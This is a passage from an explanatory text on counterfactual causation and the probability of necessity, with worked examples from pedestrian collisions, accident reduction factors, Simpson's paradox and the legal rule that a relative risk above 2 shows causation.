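In the abduction step, the collision rules out the fourth row, and the probability of each of the other seven rows rises from 1/8 to 1/7. The action step sets the speed to 15 m/s and leaves the reaction time and the distance unchanged. In the prediction step, the car still hits the pedestrian in four of the seven rows and stops in time in three, so PN is 3/7, or about 0.43.

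Skipping the abduction step would give 4/8, because the car avoids the pedestrian in four of the eight rows at 15 m/s. But one of those four is the row in which the car also stops in time at 20 m/s, and the collision rules that row out.

The fraction 3/7 also depends on how likely each row was to begin with. If a 2-second reaction were twice as likely as a 1-second reaction, PN would fall to 4/11, or about 0.36.

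### Adding evidence about the throw

A car that hits a pedestrian usually throws them forward, and further at higher speeds. The distance from the point of impact to where the pedestrian came to rest is therefore evidence about the impact speed.

In the table, speeding was a but-for cause in all three of the possible collisions with an impact speed below 16 m/s, and in none of the four with an impact speed above it. A low impact speed means that the car had nearly stopped, so a slightly lower initial speed would have avoided the collision. A more violent impact makes it less likely that speeding was a but-for cause, because the driver had braked for only a short distance or not at all, and would probably have hit the pedestrian even when driving at 15 m/s.

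Suppose a short throw has probability 0.9 after a slow impact and 0.2 after a fast one. By Bayes' rule, PN after a short throw is

(3 × 0.9) / (3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) = 2.7 / 3.5 ≈ 0.77

After a long throw it is

(3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 3.5 ≈ 0.09

If a claimant had to show that speeding was more likely than not a but-for cause, evidence of the collision alone would not be enough. Adding evidence of a short throw would meet that standard, while adding evidence of a long throw would leave the claimant far short of it.

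Given a collision, short and long throws are equally likely, with probability 3.5/7 each, so the two results, 2.7/3.5 and 0.3/3.5, average to the original figure of 3/7. This follows from the rules of probability and holds for any evidence, so if one possible finding would raise PN, another must lower it. Before measuring the throw, an investigator therefore cannot expect the measurement to help one side in particular.

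The measurement also makes the answer less sensitive to the initial probabilities. If a 2-second reaction is twice as likely as a 1-second reaction, PN after a short throw is 0.72 instead of 0.77.

### Why conditional probabilities are not enough

The braking formula gives the outcome at any speed for a given reaction time and distance. But analysts often know only how frequently an outcome follows a cause, in which case the three steps may not give a unique answer.

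*Probabilistic Counterfactuals* (Balke and Pearl, 1997) illustrates this with a captain and a rifleman called Bob. The captain signals either "shoot" or "release", which means hold fire, and Bob obeys each signal 90% of the time. Today the captain signalled a release and Bob did not fire. Would he have fired if the captain had signalled him to shoot?

One explanation of the exceptions is that Bob's gun jams 10% of the time. To match both percentages, he must also fire regardless of the signal 10% of the time and follow the signal the remaining 80%. He didn't fire today, which rules out the cases where he fires regardless. That leaves the 80% where he follows the signal and the 10% where his gun jams, so the probability that he would have fired if signaled is 0.8/0.9, or 8/9.

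Another explanation is that Bob confuses the two signals 10% of the time. In that case, since he held his fire at the release signal, he did not confuse them today and would certainly have fired at the other signal. The two explanations predict the same frequencies, as the gambler's two games do.

In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, first presented in 1994, Balke and Pearl (2013) use the same percentages for two people, Ann and Bob, who both missed a party. For the case where Bob sometimes misses parties because he is ill, they put the probability that he would have come if Ann had at 90%. This figure leaves out the abduction step. Bob's absence is slight evidence that he was ill, and taking it into account gives 8/9, as in the later report.

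The same problem arises in a causal Bayesian network, a causal diagram that has a table of conditional probabilities for each variable instead of an equation. According to *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), Pearl's three steps are correct for structural models, but he was wrong to say that they also work for these networks.

Without a known equation, the analyst has to assign a probability to every way the outcome might respond. Bob has four response patterns: never fire, follow the signal, do the opposite, or always fire. An outcome with two on-off causes has 16 patterns, and one with five has more than four billion. Balke and Pearl suggest simplifying assumptions that reduce these numbers, such as that each cause acts through a separate mechanism. For a braking car, physics provides most of the simplification, because two unknown numbers determine the outcome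 at every speed.

### The twin network

The eight-row table shows which reaction times go with which distances. This matters because evidence can make background variables depend on each other even if they were independent beforehand. Given the collision, for example, a distance of 56 metres is possible only with a 2-second reaction.

Balke and Pearl therefore warn against updating each background variable separately. After a short throw, the probability of a 1-second reaction is 0.57, and the probabilities of the four distances are 0.11, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.26. An investigator who treated the two variables as independent would calculate a PN of 0.62 from these figures instead of 0.77. The error comes from the two rows that combine a 2-second reaction with 32 or 44 metres, where speeding made no difference. Their total probability is 0.11, but assuming independence raises it to 0.27.

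The investigator could avoid the error by storing a probability for every combination. This is easy with eight, but ten background variables with ten values each would produce ten billion combinations.

In 1994, Balke and Pearl proposed an alternative that later authors call the twin network. It is a single diagram with one side for what happened and the other for what would have happened if the cause had been different. The model variables appear twice because they can take different values on the two sides. The background variables appear once, with arrows to both sides, because changing the cause does not affect them.

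For the braking car, the actual side contains the speed, the impact and the throw. The hypothetical side has its own speed and impact, and both sides share the reaction time and the distance. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Enter the evidence on the actual side: a speed of 20 m/s, a collision and a short throw.
- On the hypothetical side, remove any arrows into the speed and set it to 15 m/s.
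- Use the standard updating methods for Bayesian networks to find the probability that there is no hypothetical collision.

The short throw makes some combinations of reaction time and distance more likely. The same two variables feed the hypothetical side of the diagram, so this information carries over and we don't need to write out all the updated probabilities. The diagram's structure preserves the dependence between reaction time and distance. The answer is 0.77, the same as in the table.

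The investigator does not need to duplicate every variable. If the model included the weather, one weather variable could serve both the actual and hypothetical sides, because driving more slowly does not change the weather. The hypothetical throw is also unnecessary when the question is only whether there would have been a collision. Davis adds two variables to his diagram of a pedestrian collision, the hypothetical initial speed and the hypothetical impact speed.

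The twin network takes longer to process than the original diagram because it is larger, but the increase is limited. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, measure the difficulty of a network by its treewidth, a number that is low when the diagram resembles a tree and rises as its connections become more tangled. The running time of standard exact methods grows exponentially with treewidth. They prove that if the original diagram has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. A counterfactual question therefore takes at most roughly the square of the time needed for an ordinary one, and on randomly generated models the average gap was smaller than this worst case suggests. This result applies when the analyst already has all the equations and the probabilities of the background states.

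Researchers are still looking for methods that take less computation. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) proposes a method that works with one world instead of the twin network's two. It is designed for ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities.

### When there are too many states to add up

Some exact calculations remain impractical even with a twin network. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) notes that updating probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general. This means that no known method is fast for all networks.

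Collision models add a difficulty because reaction times and distances vary continuously, so the sum over background states becomes an integral. Davis's model has five uncertain background quantities, including the car's initial speed and the friction between its tyres and the road. Dividing each into 100 values would produce ten billion combinations, and a coarser division could miss the narrow range that fits a measured skid mark. Davis concluded in 2001 that exact methods for networks with finitely many states were not well suited to accident reconstruction, and he used random sampling instead.

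The simplest way to sample is to draw a reaction time, a distance and the other quantities at random, simulate the outcome, and keep the draw if it matches the evidence. PN is then approximately the proportion of kept draws in which a car at the lower speed would have stopped in time. This works well in the eight-row example because seven draws in eight produce a collision. But if the evidence includes a skid mark of 22 metres, a throw of 15 metres and a particular injury, almost every draw fails to match, so the computer spends nearly all its time on simulations that are discarded.

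### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling avoids this waste by starting from a state that fits the evidence and changing one unknown quantity at a time. At each step, the computer draws a new value for one quantity from its probability distribution given the evidence and the current values of the others. After many rounds, the share of rounds spent in each state is close to that state's updated probability.

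In the example of the braking car with a short throw, the computer starts with a reaction time of 1 second and a distance of 32 metres. The first step keeps the distance at 32 metres and draws a new reaction time. A 1-second reaction would give a slow impact, which produces a short throw with probability 0.9, and a 2-second reaction would give a fast impact, which produces a short throw with probability 0.2. The computer therefore chooses 1 second with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and 2 seconds otherwise.

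Suppose the computer draws 2 seconds. It keeps this value and draws a new distance. The relative weights of 20, 32, 44 and 56 metres are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, so it chooses 56 metres with probability 0.6. It then checks whether a car at 15 m/s would have hit the pedestrian in the new state, records the answer and begins the next round. Over many rounds, the proportion with no hypothetical collision approaches 0.77, the exact value of PN.

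The computer only compares the possible values of one quantity while holding the rest fixed. No step requires summing over all the states, so the method remains usable when a model has many unknowns.

*Explaining the Gibbs Sampler* (Casella and George, 1992) shows why Gibbs sampling works, using a case with two unknowns that each have two values. If the current state has the correct probability distribution, redrawing one unknown from its conditional distribution keeps the distribution correct. If a round of redraws can also lead from any state to any other, the draws converge on the correct distribution from any starting point.

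In the example, the run starts with a reaction time of 1 second, so the probability of that value is initially 1. It falls to 0.82 after one round, 0.70 after two and 0.63 after three. The correct probability is 0.57, and each round after the first roughly halves the remaining difference. Analysts usually discard the early rounds, known as the burn-in, so that the starting point has little effect on the result.

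Convergence can be much slower, or fail altogether. Suppose other evidence showed that the impact speed was between 14 and 19 m/s. Only two rows of the table would remain, 1 second with 32 metres and 2 seconds with 44 metres. Speeding was a but-for cause in the first and not in the second, so PN is 1/2. But the sampler can't move between the two rows, because it changes only one quantity at a time and the rows differ in both reaction time and distance. It would stay in whichever row it started in, and give a PN of 1 for the first or 0 for the second. Drawing the two quantities together would solve the problem.

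In realistic models the barrier is usually weaker, but Casella and George warn that a run may still stay in a small part of the possible range for a long time, and that convergence checks are not foolproof. A common precaution is to start several runs in different places and see whether they agree. In the two-row example, this would expose the problem if the runs started in different rows.

The method became popular after Stuart and Donald Geman used it to process images in 1984, although it builds on work from the 1950s. Davis first applied it to two collisions in *Using graphical Markov models and Gibbs sampling to reconstruct vehicle/pedestrian accidents*, to estimate the vehicle's speed and its position when the driver noticed the danger. In his 2001 study, he added the hypothetical speeds to the diagram, so that each draw also showed whether the car would have stopped in time at the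 speed limit.

For each collision in that study, Davis used a program called BUGS to run three sequences from different starting values. After a burn-in of 5,000 rounds, he ran each sequence for another 50,000 and kept every tenth draw so that successive draws would be less similar. He then used standard tests to check that the sequences had converged and that the sample was large enough. If 5,000 draws are close to independent, the typical random error in a probability near one half is about 0.007. In the braking example, doubling the relative probability of a slow reaction changed PN by ten times that amount.

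## How accident reduction factors differ from the probability of necessity

Engineers seldom have enough evidence to reconstruct every crash on a road. To predict how many crashes a lower speed limit or a new crossing would prevent, they usually turn to an accident reduction factor (RF), the proportional fall in the accident rate after a safety measure:

RF = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

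If crashes at a junction fall from 10 a year to 7 after a safety measure is introduced, while the traffic stays the same, the reduction factor (RF) is 0.3. Engineers now often use the crash modification factor (CMF) instead, which is the crash rate with the measure divided by the rate without it. Here it is 0.7, or one minus RF. An engineer who expects 20 crashes a year at a similar junction without the measure would multiply by 0.7 and predict 14 with it. The US Federal Highway Administration keeps an online clearinghouse of published CMFs for this purpose.

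The probability that the measure would have prevented a given crash from before the change is a probability of necessity (PN), with the absence of the measure as the cause. Whether this PN equals the RF of 30% depends on how the researchers obtained the two rates and on whether the measure ever causes a crash.

### Where the factors come from

Researchers estimate most of these factors by comparing crash counts, either at the same sites before and after a change or between sites with and without the measure. Davis (2006), in *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk*, repeats a warning from the engineer Ezra Hauer that the choice of sites can bias the result. Suppose that many junctions each average two crashes a year, with random variation, and that an engineer treats only those that had four or more last year. The treated junctions averaged about 4.5 crashes that year. If the measure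 did nothing, they would still fall back to about two the next year, so RF would appear to be 0.56 although PN would be zero for every crash. Davis concludes that RF is better understood as a property of the measure that the formula may or may not estimate reliably.

Well-designed studies are also scarce. In 2001, Davis noted that engineers lacked even questionable estimates for pedestrian accidents on local streets. Research on US speed limits was more plentiful but inconsistent. After Congress relaxed the national limit on rural freeways and later repealed it, some researchers reported more accidents, some fewer, and others no change.

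Statistical adjustment can correct for known differences between sites, but the estimate may depend on the method. Karwa, Slavković and Donnell (2011), in *Causal Inference in Transportation Safety Studies*, asked whether more reflective lane markings reduce crashes at night. They had 5,916 monthly observations of 192 road segments in North Carolina, and only about 6% of the observations included a relevant crash. More reflective markings generally lowered the probability of a crash, but the size of the effect varied with the method of adjustment. They excluded crashes that the police attributed to alcohol, classing them as human error. An investigator applying the but-for test would include these crashes, because a drunk driver might have stayed on the road if the markings had been brighter.

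### When the excess risk ratio equals PN

The excess risk ratio is the risk among the exposed minus the risk among the unexposed, divided by the risk among the exposed. If "exposed" means that a road lacks the safety measure, this is the formula for RF. Pearl proved in 1999 that the excess risk ratio equals PN under two assumptions.

Exogeneity is the absence of confounding: how cases would respond to the cause is independent of whether they were exposed to it. In symbols,

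P(Y₁ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and P(Y₀ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = 0)

Random assignment of the exposure would ensure this. The treated junctions violate it, because the engineer chose them after an unusually bad year.

Monotonicity is the assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome, so no case has Y₁ = 0 and Y₀ = 1. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention". It is a stronger assumption than that the cause raises the risk on average.

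Without monotonicity, there are four kinds of case: the outcome occurs with or without the cause, only with it, only without it, or not at all.

1. Among the exposed, the outcome occurs in the "either way" cases and the "only with the cause" cases. The risk P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the sum of these two proportions.
2. Among the unexposed, it occurs in the "either way" cases and the "only without the cause" cases. Monotonicity says that there are none of the latter, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) is the proportion of "either way" cases.
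3. By exogeneity, "either way" cases are equally common in both groups.
4. Subtracting the unexposed risk from the exposed risk therefore leaves the proportion of exposed cases in which the outcome occurs only with the cause.
5. PN is the share of these cases among all exposed cases with the outcome, so the last step is to divide by P(Y = 1 | X = 1).

The result is

PN = [P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1 − 1/RR

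where RR, the relative risk, is the exposed risk divided by the unexposed risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 pedestrians, speeding cars hit 5% and other cars hit 2%, so the formula gives 3/5, or 0.6. This matches the count of 15 avoidable collisions out of 25.

The formula can be completely wrong if either assumption is false. The gambler wins half the time whether he bets on heads or tails, so the excess risk ratio is zero, but PN for a winning bet is 1. There is no confounding, but monotonicity fails because betting on heads instead of tails loses when the coin lands tails. With the two riflemen, the prisoner always dies when A shoots and never when A does not, so the excess risk ratio is 1, but PN for A's shot is zero. Monotonicity holds because shooting never saves the prisoner, but the captain's signal confounds the comparison by causing both A and B to shoot.

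Epidemiologists often call the excess risk ratio the "attributable fraction". Pearl considers the name misleading because the ratio consists only of observed frequencies and does not measure attribution without causal assumptions. He also notes that monotonicity is not testable in general, so researchers have to justify it from their knowledge of the subject.

### Leukaemia deaths in Utah

Pearl illustrates the formula with leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah who had high or low exposure to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. He adapted the figures from a statistics textbook for lawyers, converting years of observation into numbers of children by assuming that each child was observed for ten years.

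| | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Children who died of leukaemia | 30 | 16 |
| Other children | 69,130 | 59,010 |
| Total | 69,160 | 59,026 |
| Deaths per 100,000 | 43.4 | 27.1 |

The relative risk is 1.60, so PN is 1 − 1/1.60, or about 0.375. At the lower death rate, about 18.75 of the highly exposed children would have died instead of 30, a difference of 11.25 deaths, or 37.5% of the 30. The data do not show which children these were, so each of the 30 deaths receives the same PN. Because the comparison group had low exposure rather than none, 0.375 is the probability that a highly exposed child who died would have survived with low exposure.

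Both assumptions are open to question. Pearl suggests that terrain and altitude might affect a child's exposure to both fallout and cosmic radiation, which would violate exogeneity unless the analyst adjusted for them. Robins and Greenland doubted monotonicity because doctors use radiation to treat cancer, so some children could conceivably have benefited from it.

Pearl also treats the observed proportions as exact probabilities, but with only 46 deaths, chance could have affected them substantially. A rough 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.87 to 2.9. PN would be about 0.66 at the upper end, and there would be no excess deaths to attribute at the lower end.

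### One number for every crash

Davis uses Pearl's result to interpret the engineer's RF. He writes that an RF from a well-designed study is a PN "computed assuming minimal knowledge of how accidents actually occur". It takes into account only that the crash happened and that the measure was absent.

In the example of the braking car, PN was 3/7 given only the collision, and evidence about the throw changed it to 0.77 or 0.09, depending on what it showed. RF corresponds to the 3/7. An engineer estimating next year's crashes can use RF alone, because the individual probabilities average to that figure. But for the person who was hit, whether PN is 0.77 or 0.09 may decide the case.

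RF also depends on which cause the measure removes. In the example of the 1,000 pedestrians, strict enforcement that slowed only the speeding cars would have an RF of 0.43. This is the probability of avoidance for speeding, whereas the PN for speeding is 0.6. The 0.43 is also the PN for the lack of enforcement, which was present in all 35 collisions.

### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

To connect individual crashes with the total, Davis considers every conflict between a vehicle and a pedestrian on the roads in question. He counts as conflicts all collisions and all occasions when a driver had to brake to avoid one. For each conflict j, h1ⱼ is 1 if the vehicle struck the pedestrian and 0 if it did not. The potential response h2ⱼ is 1 if the vehicle would have struck the pedestrian with all drivers obeying the speed limit, and 0 otherwise. The fall in the number of collisions is then

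Δ = Σ(h1ⱼ − h2ⱼ) over conflicts with h1ⱼ = 1, plus Σ(h1ⱼ − h2ⱼ) over conflicts with h1ⱼ = 0

Each term in the first sum is 1 if enforcement would have prevented the collision and 0 otherwise. Each term in the second is −1 if enforcement would have caused a collision and 0 otherwise. Crash records can help estimate only the first sum, because the conflicts in the second ended safely and nobody investigated them.

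Suppose there were 100 crashes before a measure, and that it would prevent 40 of them and cause 10 new ones. There would then be 70 crashes afterwards, so RF is 0.30. But the measure would have prevented 40 of the 100 crashes that happened, so their mean PN is 0.40. In general,

RF = mean PN − (new crashes / crashes before)

If the measure caused 40 new crashes instead of 10, RF would be zero, but the mean PN would still be 0.40. A road authority would have no reason to adopt the measure, even though its absence was a but-for cause of 40 of the crashes.

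When Davis adds up the individual probabilities to estimate the reduction, he assumes that the second sum is zero, which is the monotonicity assumption applied to roads. He returned to this assumption in *Crash reconstruction and crash modification factors* (2014), where he examines when reconstructed crashes can be used to estimate a CMF. The analyst needs an equation for the type of crash, another for how the measure changes that equation's inputs, and estimates of the initial conditions in each crash. They then simulate each crash with the measure in place and count how many still occur. Davis shows that this gives a lower bound on the CMF, and that the bound equals the CMF if the effect of the measure is monotonic.

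In the example, 60 of the 100 crashes would still happen with the measure, so the simulation gives 0.60. The true CMF is 0.70 because ten new crashes would also happen. The simulation overstates the measure's benefit because it starts from crashes that happened and so leaves out the new ones. Reconstructing more crashes would not correct this error.

### Can a slower car cause a collision?

In 2001, Davis used the mechanics of braking to argue for monotonicity. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so if a fast car could stop in time, a slower one could too.

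This settles the matter for a pedestrian who is standing in the road, but a car can also avoid a collision by getting past before the pedestrian arrives. In his 2006 report, Davis used a model that allows for this. The car starts at distance x₁ from the crossing point with speed v₁, and the pedestrian starts at distance x₂ with speed v₂. With reaction time t and braking rate a, there is no collision if either

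x₁/v₁ < x₂/v₂ (the car passes first), or x₁ > v₁t + v₁²/(2a) (the car stops in time)

Suppose a child is 3.5 metres from the crossing point and runs towards it at 2 m/s, arriving after 1.75 seconds. A car 4.5 metres long is 28 metres from the same point, and its driver takes 2 seconds to react. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car reaches the point after 1.4 seconds and clears it after 1.63 seconds, just before the child gets there. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car arrives after 1.87 seconds, when the child is in front of it, and hits the child at full speed because the driver has not yet begun to brake.

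This encounter ends in a collision at any speed between about 10.4 and 16 m/s under Davis's two conditions, which ignore the length of the car. The car can stop in time at lower speeds and passes first at higher ones. Lowering the speed from 20 to 15 m/s would cause a collision, but lowering it to 10 m/s would not. Whether monotonicity holds can therefore depend on how far the measure reduces speeds.

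Davis's list of conflicts would also omit this encounter. At 20 m/s the driver passes without braking, so there is no collision or emergency stop. A complete count of crashes caused would have to include pedestrians whom a car narrowly missed without slowing down.

This does not mean that lower speeds are more dangerous overall. The slower car hits the child when the faster one would have passed only if she arrives within a window of about a quarter of a second, and at lower speeds many other pedestrians escape because the driver can stop. RF gives the balance between these two groups, while PN for a pedestrian who was hit depends only on whether she would have escaped at the other speed.

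### Twenty-five residential streets

Davis used the same model to show how population figures can hide an effect present in individual encounters. He and his colleagues wanted to identify the residential streets most in need of traffic calming, and to predict the effect of lowering their speed limit from 30 to 25 mph. Pedestrian collisions on such streets are too rare to study with ordinary statistics, so the team simulated them.

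In the simulation, heedless pedestrians run into the street and stop in the path of the traffic. The team used portable counters to measure vehicle speeds and the gaps between vehicles on 25 streets, and aerial photographs to measure the distance from the buildings to the road. They based the pedestrians' running speeds on data for boys of about ten or eleven, and the drivers' reaction times and braking rates on published tests. Repeated random draws then gave a collision probability for each street.

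The team tried to replace the simulations with a simpler formula, using a logistic regression of collision probability on traffic volume and mean speed:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.82 + 0.018 × volume + 0.0053 × mean speed

The coefficient for volume was six times its standard error of 0.003, while the coefficient for speed was about a third of its standard error of 0.015. Leaving speed out barely worsened the predictions. An engineer with only these results might conclude that speed doesn't matter on residential streets.

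But speed mattered in the encounters that produced the data. For most reasonable values of the other inputs, whether a collision occurred depended on whether the car's speed exceeded a threshold. When Davis raised the mean speed on one street and kept everything else fixed, the collision probability rose roughly linearly.

The line was steeper on busier streets, with a slope roughly proportional to traffic volume. Volume varied tenfold across the 25 streets, while mean speed varied by a factor of two at most, so the differences in volume hid the effect of speed in the combined data. Davis calls it an ecological fallacy to conclude from such data that speed does not affect the risk. He suggests that researchers could have found the effect by grouping streets by volume and choosing a range of speeds within each group, but they would have needed to know something about the mechanism to see that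 this was necessary.

These collisions show that the association across sites can be weak even when speed has a high PN in many individual collisions. Because they were simulated, they are not evidence of how much speed matters on real streets.

### A speed limit that appears to double the risk

Combining sites can even reverse the apparent effect of a measure. Davis constructed an example from two of the streets, sites 22 and 27b. He first simulated each street with the current limit and then with a strictly enforced 25 mph limit, under which drivers who preferred a higher speed drove at exactly 25 mph and everyone else drove as before. Collisions fell from 10 to 5 per 1,000 pedestrians at site 22, and from 64 to 55 per 1,000 at site 27b. He then multiplied these probabilities by invented numbers of pedestrians to imitate a before-and-after study:

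| | Collisions / encounters before | Collisions / encounters after | RF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 22 | 22 / 2,190 | 4 / 820 | 0.51 |
| Site 27b | 24 / 370 | 76 / 1,380 | 0.15 |
| Both sites | 46 / 2,560 | 80 / 2,200 | −1.02 |

The new limit reduces the risk on each street, but in the combined figures the risk doubles, from 1.8% to 3.6%. Davis gives the ratio as 2.06, but this is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the risks is 2.02. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association within each group weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. It arises here because the share of encounters on the more dangerous street rose from 14% before the change to 63% afterwards.

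The figures an engineer should use depend on why the pedestrians moved. If they would have moved to site 27b whatever the speed limit was, the combined comparison is confounded, and the engineer should estimate the effect on each street separately. Assuming monotonicity also holds on each street, about 11.3 of the 22 earlier collisions at site 22 and 3.6 of the 24 at site 27b would not have happened under the new limit, so the mean PN for all 46 is about 0.32.

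Alternatively, the new limit might have led people to walk along the more dangerous street. The policy's total effect would then be to increase collisions, and the combined figures would measure that effect correctly. Davis says the result would still not be a PN, because exogeneity fails. But if the limit influences where people walk and nothing else influences both the limit and the collisions, the assumption that fails is monotonicity, since the limit prevents some collisions and causes others by moving pedestrians. The negative RF is enough to show that it is not a PN, because a probability cannot be below zero.

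### Relative risk above 2

Courts face the same problem when the only evidence about the cause of a claimant's illness comes from studies of groups. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, PN = 1 − 1/RR, so PN is above one half exactly when the relative risk (RR) is above 2. Some US courts have adopted this threshold as a test of whether an exposure "more probably than not" caused an illness. Jin Tian and Pearl cite the 1994 edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for US judges, in connection with the rule. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a New York federal court excluded an expert's opinion and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above 2. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a defence lawyer's blog post, lists this decision among others.

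According to Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in the handbook's third edition, epidemiology does not address specific causation. That is a legal question, which courts have answered by reasoning from the standard of proof. Some diseases hardly raise the question. Asbestosis does not occur without exposure to asbestos, so the relative risk is infinite and PN is 1. The chapter also notes that courts often need no scientific evidence of causation for traumatic injuries, where the mechanism is well understood or the harm follows quickly. (A fourth edition of the handbook, by Kagan, Kaye and colleagues (2025), *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*, has since revised or replaced every chapter.)

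Tian and Pearl show that the rule is conservative if there is no confounding. Even without monotonicity, PN is then at least 1 − 1/RR, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above one half. This guarantee does not hold with confounding, as the example of the two riflemen shows.

A relative risk below 2 does not show that PN is below one half. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 exposed people fall ill, compared with 20 in every 1,000 unexposed. The relative risk is 1.5 and the excess risk ratio is one third. But the exposure may have protected 10 of the 20 exposed people who would otherwise have fallen ill, and caused the illness in 20 others. In that case, 20 of the 30 ill people would have been healthy without the exposure, so PN is two thirds.

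Even where monotonicity holds, evidence about the claimant can move PN above or below the group figure. The relative risk in the Utah data is 1.6, but a child's medical history or measured dose might make radiation a more or less likely cause in that child's case.

Another dispute concerns exposures that make a disease occur earlier. Suppose 20 people in a group would have fallen ill in the eighth year of a ten-year study, but the exposure made them ill in the seventh. The number of cases after ten years is the same with or without the exposure, so the relative risk is 1, even though all 20 became ill a year early. The judges' handbook gives such acceleration as a reason not to rely on a doubling of risk. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk within specific periods after the first exposure, which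 here would show an excess of cases in the seventh year. But the court would still have to decide whether the harm was the disease or the lost year of health.

### The claimant's own characteristics

*The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome* (Freedman and Stark, 1999) examines the rule using the case of a vaccine and a rare nerve disorder that some people developed after receiving it. The two statisticians acknowledge the appeal of a definite threshold, but they point to the familiar problems of bias and confounding, and add that the claimant may differ from the people in the studies. A relative risk is an average over a group, and the claimant may have been more or less susceptible than most of its members.

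In Davis's example of two streets, PN depends on whether the court knows which street the collision was on. Suppose that a pedestrian was hit under the old limit, that the shift of pedestrians was unrelated to the limit, and that monotonicity holds on each street. If the court knows only that the collision was on one of the two streets, PN is 0.32 and the claim fails. If it learns that the collision was at site 22, PN is 0.51 and the claim narrowly succeeds. If the collision was at site 27b, PN is 0.15 and the claim fails.

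Tian and Pearl read Freedman and Stark as implying that the court should consider only people who share the claimant's characteristics. They reply that, taken to the extreme, this would mean describing everything relevant about the claimant. PN would then be either zero or one, and a standard of "more probable than not" would have no purpose, which they doubt lawmakers intended. In their view, the standard requires courts to ignore characteristics for which there are no data, and to use the most specific ones for which reliable data exist. They add that PN, unlike an average effect, always takes into account the claimant's exposure and injury.

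This is a reasonable account of what the legal standard requires, and it explains why PN can properly change as evidence arrives. But the difficulty remains for a claimant whose relevant characteristics nobody has studied, and two experts may disagree about which data are reliable enough to use. Crash investigators often have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because a skid mark or a throw distance is specific to the collision. They can use physics and crash tests to relate it to the car's speed without finding a large group of people who were hit in the same way.

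## What population data can establish without knowledge of the mechanism

Researchers who study a drug or a pollutant rarely have anything like the braking formula. They have counts of how many people were exposed and how many in the exposed and unexposed groups fell ill. Such counts can sometimes confine the probability of necessity (PN) to a narrow range, and occasionally determine it exactly. In other cases, PN could be anything from zero to one, no matter how many people the researchers count.

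### A bet on a fair coin

Pearl illustrates this with the gambler's winning bet on heads. PN is 1 if the bookmaker pays whenever the bet matches the coin, and 0 if the bookmaker ignores the bet and pays whenever the coin lands heads. The records of bets and winnings look the same under both rules.

A randomized experiment would not distinguish the two rules either. If a researcher assigned the bets at random, those who bet on heads and those who bet on tails would each still win half the time under both rules. Randomization removes confounding, but there was none here. To distinguish the rules, the researcher would need to know what both bets would have paid on the same toss, but each gambler makes only one bet.

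The records are also compatible with every value in between. Suppose the bookmaker secretly applies the matching rule to a random 30% of tosses and ignores the bet on the rest. Each bet still wins half the time, but only 30% of the winning bets on heads would have lost as bets on tails, so PN is 0.3. Any other percentage would produce the same win rates.

Pearl calls a quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the analyst's assumptions and agree on the probabilities of the observed variables also agree on that quantity. An extra assumption can therefore make a quantity identifiable by ruling out some models. The average effect of the bet is identifiable from a randomized experiment, but identifying PN also requires some knowledge of the payout rule. More tosses would not replace that knowledge, because they only reduce sampling error.

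### Eight kinds of case

When PN is not identifiable, the data may still rule out some of its values. In 2000, Tian and Pearl worked out the whole range that a given set of data allows. A person either has the exposure or does not, and in both groups the two potential responses can combine in four ways. This makes eight kinds of case, and each letter below stands for a proportion of the population:

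| When the outcome would occur | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the exposure | a₁ | a₀ |
| Only with the exposure | b₁ | b₀ |
| Only without the exposure | c₁ | c₀ |
| Never | d₁ | d₀ |

The exposed people who had the outcome make up a₁ + b₁, and the exposure was a but-for cause only for those in b₁, so PN is b₁ / (a₁ + b₁).

An observational study, in which people choose their own exposure, fixes four sums. As before, x and y stand for the presence of the cause and the outcome, and x′ and y′ for their absence:

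- a₁ + b₁ = P(x, y)
- c₁ + d₁ = P(x, y′)
- a₀ + c₀ = P(x′, y)
- b₀ + d₀ = P(x′, y′)

A randomized trial shows how often the outcome would occur if everyone had the exposure, and how often if nobody did. This fixes two more:

- a₁ + b₁ + a₀ + b₀ = P(Y₁ = 1)
- a₁ + c₁ + a₀ + c₀ = P(Y₀ = 1)

The analyst then finds the smallest and largest values of PN that satisfy all these equations, with no proportion below zero. This is a linear programming problem, which means optimizing a quantity under linear constraints. Tian and Pearl used a program by Balke that returns general formulas, but for PN the reasoning is short enough to follow by hand.

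If nobody had the exposure, the outcome would occur in a proportion P(Y₀ = 1) of the population. Some of these people are the unexposed people who had the outcome anyway, P(x′, y). The rest, a₁ + c₁, are exposed people who would have had the outcome without the exposure. PN is lowest when as many of them as possible belong to a₁, and highest when as many as possible belong to c₁. The bounds are

max(0, [P(y) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(x, y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [P(Y₀ = 0) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y))

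Tian and Pearl describe these bounds as sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires further data or assumptions. The bounds use trial data only from the unexposed group, since P(Y₁ = 1) does not appear in them.

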